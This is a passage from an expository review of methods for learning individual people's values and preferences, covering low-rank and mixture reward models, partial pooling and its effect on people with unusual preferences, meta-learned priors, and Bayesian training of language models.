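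Suppose R₁ gives the direct answer a lead of 2.2 and R₂ gives the answer with caveats the same lead. For a new person with weight w on R₁, the direct answer's lead is 2.2 × (2w − 1). If they choose it in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting w is 0.75. If they choose it all four times, the best-fitting w is 1, the maximum. But someone who chooses direct answers only 75% of the time would still choose them in all four comparisons 32% of the time. LoRe does not moderate the extreme estimate because it has no prior over the weights. It uses data from other people to learn the ways preferences can differ, but not how much they usually differ, like a learner who knows which colours to expect in a bag but has no estimate of α.

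Two other methods restrain such estimates. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) puts a Dirichlet prior on the weights, the type of prior used in the marble model, and updates it for each user profile. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, penalises large weights, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. The first prior pulls the estimate for a new person towards equal weights, and the second pulls it towards zero weights, meaning indifference. A full hierarchical model would pull it towards the weights that people typically have. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a network can instead infer a new person's reward directly from a few examples.

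Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people whose comparisons had played no part in training the shared functions:

| Data | New people | Comparisons from each | Accuracy, one reward | Accuracy, LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated, and their rewards are weighted sums of ten reward functions, so LoRe's assumption is true by construction. The gain was small for the Reddit annotators, who are real people. PRISM provides the strongest evidence, since a ten-point gain from about four comparisons suggests that people's tastes in answers vary along a few shared dimensions. Two other personalised methods did worse than the single reward on the same new people.

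The mixture model by Shen and colleagues assumes distinct kinds of preference instead of a continuum. Each kind k has its own reward function, and the probability of a choice is an average over the kinds:

P(answer 1 preferred) = Σ P(kind k | prompt) × F(rₖ(answer 1) − rₖ(answer 2))

In the example with caveats, a mixture weighted 60% and 40% predicts the same 58% as a single reward. It predicts better only if something indicates which kind applies. For this, Shen and colleagues use the prompt and a short description of what the user wants. A second network, the router, converts these into weights. Its training targets come from a rule that multiplies each kind's current weight by the probability of the observed choice under that kind, raised to a power. When that power is 1, the rule is Bayes' rule, and one choice of the answer with caveats would raise the weight on the second kind from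 40% to 86%.

After about 50 labelled examples per criterion, the mixture reached 82.2% accuracy on a dataset called RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single reward. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, the mixture reached 78.3% and the single reward 76.3%. When both models trained on other data before the RPR test, the mixture led by only one to four points. The "kinds" in these tests were criteria such as clarity and humour, not groups of people, and the description specified which one the router should apply. The results show that a network can learn several standards from mixed comparisons and switch between them on request, but not that it can discover groups of people with different values.

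### Values or directions of disagreement

A prior over abstract values needs dimensions that correspond to values. Methods like LoRe fit whichever dimensions best predict comparisons, and many sets of dimensions predict equally well. Suppose a person's reward is 3 × caution + 1 × length. This equals 2 × (caution + length) + 1 × (caution − length), so a system could describe the same person as valuing "thoroughness" twice as much as "concise caution". Rewriting everyone's weights this way leaves every prediction unchanged. LoRe's limits on the weights rule out some of these alternatives, but generally not all.

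Freedman notes that learned dimensions are "not inherently interpretable". In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly warn against confusing a representation of people's preferences with the people it stands for. The dimensions also depend on the network's features. If the features cannot distinguish an honest answer from a flattering one, no dimension can represent a difference in how much people value honesty. A value that everyone holds equally strongly, such as not wanting to be poisoned, will not show up in the differences between people's weights, however important it is.

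One alternative is to name the values first. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate reward function for each named value and represents a person's value system as a weighted combination of them. Freedman's demonstration used six dimensions from moral psychology, including care, loyalty and purity. It estimated weights from a simulated person's comparisons, and those weights ordered pairs of new answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. But Freedman had given the simulated people weights on exactly those six dimensions, and each answer came with a score on each dimension. With real people, somebody has to choose the values and work out how far each answer serves each one.

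In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models level off at 70–75% accuracy without information about the user, while a model given the user's true criteria reaches 98–99%. There would be better reason to call a learned dimension a value if a person's weight on it stayed stable for months and predicted their choices on unrelated subjects. LoRe's tests cover new prompts of the same general type, which is weaker evidence. Even a stable weight could reflect a stable bias, a problem for every inference from choices alone.

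### The cost to people with unusual values

Partial pooling makes an atypical person who has answered only a few questions seem more ordinary than they are. Raj's figures for PRISM show how large the effect can be. People's baselines have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points, and a single rating varies by about 23.5 points around the person's line. The ratio s²/τ² is then 4.8, so the population average counts for about as much as five of the person's own ratings. For someone who has given five ratings, the typical errors in estimating their baseline are:

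| True distance from the average | One baseline for everyone | Own ratings only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 points | 10 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 20 points | 20 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 30 points | 30 | 10.5 | 15.6 |

In general, partial pooling is more accurate than using only a person's own data if the square of their distance from the average is less than 2τ² + V. With five ratings, this holds for anyone within 18.5 points of the average. If baselines follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people are further out and would do better without pooling. After 50 ratings, the disadvantage of pooling has almost gone. For the person 30 points from the average, the error is then 4.0 with pooling and 3.3 without.

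In Raj's data, up to 23% of raters did better with separate lines than with partial pooling. Raj also reports that 28% did worse with partial pooling than with one line for everyone, and attributes this to shrinkage harming people in a minority. But partial pooling moves the estimate away from the single line and towards the person's own ratings, which usually helps someone unusual. As the first row of the table shows, those who do worse with partial pooling than with a single line are mainly typical people whose few ratings were misleading. The objection that pooling erases unusual people therefore applies far more to the single reward function that developers normally use than to partial pooling.

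Errors about preferences can be worse than errors about baselines, because the system may get the direction wrong. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how accurately reward models predict the choices of people with common and rare preferences, on two benchmarks:

| Method | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry training | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
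| VPL, a personalised method | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO, a personalised method | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| Extra weight on rare preferences | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

At 31% accuracy, the reward model usually favours the answer the person likes less. Two of the personalised methods did little or nothing to correct this, because most of their training data still came from the majority. Low-rank models have a related weakness. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a recommender with too few dimensions can give every majority user their favourite item while giving minority users popular items they dislike. Such failures can be completely invisible in total accuracy. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps these rates is wrong about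 each group by 60 percentage points but still predicts the overall share of 50% exactly.

The remedies have drawbacks. Giving rare preferences extra weight in training lowered accuracy on DSP for the majority from 78.8% to 76.4%. PAFO avoided almost all of that loss by training a specialised model for each group and then training a single model to reproduce the specialised models' outputs. This takes more training and also requires group labels, so it cannot help people nobody has recognised as a group.

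A system can also shrink a person's estimate towards those of similar people instead of towards everyone's average. If a person 20 points below the average belongs to a cluster whose members are all about 20 points below, pooling within the cluster makes their estimate more accurate. P-GenRM's learned types work somewhat like this. Its accuracy on PRISM was 65.2% when every type counted equally and 65.3% when every comparison did, so small types fared about as well as large ones. Those averages do not measure how well it worked for people who fitted none of the types, and assigning someone to the wrong cluster would pull their estimate in the wrong direction.

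When one answer has to serve many people, Freedman proposes keeping their reward models separate and choosing the answer by a vote among the models. This approach makes the treatment of minorities visible and open to change, but somebody must choose the voting rule. In Freedman's demonstration with a jury of simulated people from three centuries, changing the rule changed the winning answer to two of three questions.

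More data from unusual people would help under any of these methods, but those people would have to supply it. Based on the PRISM figures, partial pooling would need about 23 ratings from someone 20 points from the average to estimate their baseline as accurately as it estimates an average person's from five.

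## Priors learned by neural networks

The hierarchical models described so far learn numbers, such as the average weight a group gives to family, but their designers chose the structure that contains those numbers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose six moral principles, and Kim and colleagues chose 18 features of the people a car might hit. Even LoRe, which learns how people differ, assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of shared reward functions. A neural network could instead learn most of the upper level by training on many related tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. Computer scientists call this meta-learning.

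### A shared starting point

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which training adjusts in small steps, usually from random starting values. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a method for finding better starting values. It copies the network, trains the copy briefly on a few examples of one task, and tests it on other examples of that task. It then adjusts the original so that a new copy would do better on the test. After many tasks, the original can learn a new task of the same kind in a few steps.

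Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that this is a form of empirical Bayes, the shortcut that estimates a prior from everyone's data. The starting point serves as the centre of the prior, and stopping after a few steps keeps each estimate close to it. In the simplest case, where the network has one parameter and training reduces the squared error,

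estimate after k steps = θ + [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ] × (x − θ)

θ is the starting point, x is the value that best fits the new person's data, and a is the step size. The term in square brackets works like the weight in partial pooling. Suppose that shop owners in town give kin a weight of 0.4 on average, and that a weight of 0.8 best fits a new owner's few decisions. With a step size of 0.2, the estimate is 0.48 after one step, 0.60 after three and 0.80 after twenty. After three steps, the town's average and the owner's decisions therefore influence the estimate about equally.

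MAML's match with Bayesian inference is exact only for linear regression and approximate for larger networks. Basic MAML also learns only the centre of the prior. The designer chooses the number and size of the gradient steps, which affect how far estimates can move from that centre. Grant and colleagues suggest learning the steps as well, so that training can capture how parameters vary together. More recent methods, such as the one in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, learn a probability distribution over a network's parameters from a collection of datasets.

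Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to reward functions. They reasoned that household tasks have different goals but share a good deal, such as avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people. Their network practised on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, then received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often a robot that followed the inferred reward function succeeded:

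| Starting point | Move an object, familiar houses | Reach a place, familiar houses | Move an object, new houses | Reach a place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42% | 88% | 48% | 90% |
| Best average reward function for the practice tasks | 37% | 84% | 38% | 90% |
| MAML | 52% | 91% | 56% | 91% |
| MAML, before any demonstrations | 6% | 35% | 4% | 35% |

The second row shows that a reward function that suits everyone fairly well can be a poor starting point for learning about any one person. The MAML starting point was almost useless by itself for moving objects, but it was the easiest to adapt. In a simpler test with pictures of a landscape, its advantage disappeared with 20 or more demonstrations, as one would expect of a prior. The tasks differed in what the robot had to fetch or find, and people's values vary much more widely than that.

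### Copying a written prior into a network

Meta-learning can also give a neural network a prior that has already been written down. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) began with a Bayesian model of artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB", and the prior favours simple rules. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and used MAML to train a network on them.

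On 56 languages that were new to it, the network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model. An ordinary network with the same design needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian model. The trained network was also faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and a week. It could also learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, far more than the Bayesian model could handle. On this text, the prior helped most when a small network had little data or a large network had a lot. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs more English text to adjust a prior learned from artificial languages. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same method to concepts.

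A designer could do this with moral principles by generating thousands of simulated people from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model and training a network on their choices. The network would quickly infer how much weight a new person gives each principle, but someone would still have to write the principles first.

The copy may also be less faithful than it looks. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that MAML gives a network a good first guess, whereas a prior is a probability distribution over all possible guesses. They trained one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks for longer on each language and found that it increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings. The same problem appears in the formula for the new shop owner, where almost nothing remains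 of the town's average after twenty steps. In Bayesian inference, by contrast, only more data can weaken the prior's influence, however long the computer runs.

Well and colleagues also tested the network on strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the network scored perfectly on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. It recognised where a string should end for up to 38 As, but failed for every longer string up to the limit of 1,000. The Bayesian model had learned the rule, so it would be right at any length.

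*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) adds that even where the theory of Grant and colleagues applies, the learned prior doesn't have to match the distribution of the training tasks or make sense to a person. The prior is whatever starting point suits that network. So a designer who trained a network on simulated people with six moral principles could not assume that the network would represent six principles.

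### Adapting without retraining

A network can also adapt to a new person without changing its parameters, if it receives examples of that person's choices along with the question. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* applies this to reward models. In its theory, each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the weights vary across a population. The network receives a list of a person's past comparisons, each with the difference between the two answers' features and a label z, which is +1 if the person chose answer 1 and −1 if they chose answer 2. It also receives a new comparison without a label. Its output is the probability that the person will choose answer 1 in the new comparison:

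P(answer 1) = F(average of z × similarity to the new comparison)

F is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each past choice counts as a vote, and votes from comparisons similar to the one being predicted count for more. Training on many people determines which comparisons count as similar, so the similarity measure holds what the network has learned about people in general.

This simple network cannot adapt correctly to everyone. Suppose every comparison is between a relative and a stranger, and the people in training choose the relative 73% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1. Their average vote is 0.46, so the network learns to multiply the average vote by about 2.16. A new person who chooses the relative 95% of the time has a gap of 3 but an average vote of 0.905. The network estimates the gap at 1.96 and predicts that this person will choose the relative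 88% of the time, no matter how many choices it receives.

The paper calls adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but its proof covers only a network with a single layer of this kind. The choices do contain the information, since log(0.95/0.05) is about 3, and ordinary logistic regression would find it. The paper adds response times, because people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average vote divided by twice the average response time equals the utility gap.

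The researchers tested this on simulated people and on 42 real people choosing between gambles for food. They also tried GPT-2, an early language model with many layers. In the table, "unfamiliar" means people from a different distribution in the simulations, and a group of participants left out of training in the food data:

| Test | Choices only, familiar | Choices only, unfamiliar | With response times, familiar | With response times, unfamiliar |
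|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, one layer | 94% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Simulated people, GPT-2 | 93% | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| Food, GPT-2, 4 examples | 61% | 58% | 63% | 61% |
| Food, GPT-2, 16 examples | 68% | 63% | 71% | 71% |

With choices only, GPT-2 did worse than the one-layer network on unfamiliar simulated people, so using a more flexible network did not protect against a change of population. Adding response times largely solved the problem in the simulations, where people were simulated using the same model of decision-making that the method assumes, but helped less with real people. In theory, the method also averages response times across several people with identical rewards, and such people would be hard to find for a shop owner with unusual values. Outside the laboratory, people also take longer to choose for reasons unrelated to preference, such as having a long answer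 to read.

### Which acts count as similar

The employee in the print shop had to judge whether hiring a cousin and promoting a nephew were the same kind of choice. A network that learns values from feedback constantly makes such judgments, and they determine how it generalises. Suppose the average act scores 50 out of 100 for morality, and an agent learns that stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper scores 10. If it treats refusing to pay a taxi driver as very similar to stealing (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), it predicts a score of 50 − 0.8 × 40 = 18. If it treats the two as nearly unrelated (0.1), it predicts 46 and may have to refuse to pay a driver to learn the actual score.

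In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether human-like judgments of similarity help a program learn human values. They wrote descriptions of 50 acts, and 200 people rated how similar the acts were. For each of ten qualities, such as morality, fairness, loyalty and compassion, 20 other people rated every act. The researchers also collected similarity judgments from 20 language models. A simple learning program used one model's judgments at a time to learn the human ratings of 25 acts by trial and error, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

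Models with more human-like similarity judgments generally chose better-rated acts. On the new acts, the correlation was 0.63 for morality and 0.35 for fairness, but −0.24 for difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an act is depends on the person. These correlations come from repeated runs with only 20 models, so the weaker ones are uncertain. A further test provides better evidence, because every model performed better when the researchers gradually replaced its similarity judgments with the human ones.

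They also compared human similarity judgments with a deliberately irrelevant measure, the length of the descriptions. On the new acts, a program using human judgments made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000, while one using length made 438. This shows that similarity matters, but almost any sensible measure would beat length.

When nine language models chose acts directly, the correlation with reward was only 0.1, because nearly all their choices were already acceptable. Most made fewer than one immoral choice per run on average. Before the experiment, they had evidently learned what people typically think of such acts. But the ratings were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiment does not show how well a language model can learn the values of someone who disagrees with those users.

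### Language models that learn about one person

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models learn an individual's preferences. A model acted as a travel agent for a simulated customer, who chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were 624 possible customers, few enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal Bayesian answer exactly. After each round, they tested the model's predictions on new sets of flights:

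| Who predicts | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, a small language model | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on customers' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian model's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian model | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The untrained models are now well behind the best available, so their scores matter less than the effect of training. Gemma learned more from the Bayesian model's guesses than from the right answers, even though those guesses were often wrong in the early rounds. The right answer can't be reliably worked out after one round, so a model trained to copy right answers doesn't learn what the evidence supports. The training also improved recommendations of hotels and of real products in an online shop, where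 the task was too complicated for the researchers to write a full Bayesian model.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether language models have good priors over people's values. The customers' preferences were spread evenly over all the possibilities, so about as many wanted long flights as short ones. A language model that predicted a preference for short, cheap flights would have been wrong about many of these customers, even though it would have been right about most travellers. The customers also never made mistakes, so the test could not show whether a model overestimates how carefully people choose. A better test would use real people's choices and evaluate predictions separately for common and rare preferences.

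Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used probes to examine the two trained versions of Gemma. Probes are simple formulas, fitted here to compute a probability for each possible preference from the network's internal activity. The version trained on Bayesian guesses had beliefs closer to the ideal ones. It agreed with the Bayesian model's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other version, and when it disagreed, it usually recommended the Bayesian model's second choice.

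The researchers could also change this version's recommendations by inserting a different belief about the customer, although no single layer accounted for the whole effect. The version trained on true choices contained information about the customer that it did not fully use. In both versions, a probe's accuracy in reading the belief did not predict how close the recommendations were to the ideal. Someone could therefore find the right belief about a shop owner inside a network and still mispredict what the network would do.

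### Explicit and learned structure

In the flight experiment, the explicit model was the most accurate and the easiest to correct because the researchers knew every preference a customer could have, but nobody can list human values that completely. An explicit prior still needs less data when its form is roughly right. The Moral Machine model learned a useful group norm from at most 128 people with eight judgments each, while the household robots needed about a thousand practice tasks. Language models have already learned from an enormous amount of text, but a designer cannot easily find out whose values that text represents.

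An explicit model is also easier to correct. If its designer discovers that the town's average weight on kin partly reflects an unfounded fear of strangers, they can lower that weight, and every prediction that depends on it will change. A network trained on the same choices may not represent the fear separately. It can predict hiring very well without distinguishing values from biases, as Shah and colleagues found with their simulated people.

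Designers can combine Bayesian models with neural networks. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that the two describe thinking at different levels, and that Bayesian models could help people understand large networks they cannot inspect. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) uses a language model to propose questions and estimate how a user might answer, but tracks the user's preferences with explicit probabilities.

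*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) goes further and uses a language model to write many formal Bayesian models of a problem that a user describes in ordinary words. The system then averages the models' conclusions, counting a model more heavily if it fits the data better. Suppose it writes ten models of the print shop owner, six based on weights, three on a rule about relatives and one on means and ends. In the earlier choice about the evening shift, the nephew's chances under these three accounts were 23%, 95% and 50%. If the nephew gets the shift, the rule models' share of the average rises from 30% to 60%, and the share of the models based on weights falls from 60% to 29%. The employee could read all ten models and add an eleventh if none included pressure from the owner's mother.

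The differences matter most when there is no precedent. Suppose a DNA test reveals that the owner has a half-brother she has never met, and he applies for a job. The model with moral principles predicts that she will care about him as much as about her cousin, because both are kin. This may be wrong, since kinship may matter to her only among people she grew up with. But the employee can see the assumption and question it. A language model might predict better because it has learned from many accounts of such reunions.

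For a situation that nobody has written about, a neural network's prediction would depend on similarities that are hard to check. Good performance on common cases can hide a failure on rare ones, as it did with the network that could count only to 38. The Bayesian model avoided that failure because an exact rule existed and was among its hypotheses. Human values may not follow an exact rule, or the rule may not be among a model's hypotheses. A system could make predictions with both a neural network and a Bayesian model, and ask the owner when the predictions disagree.
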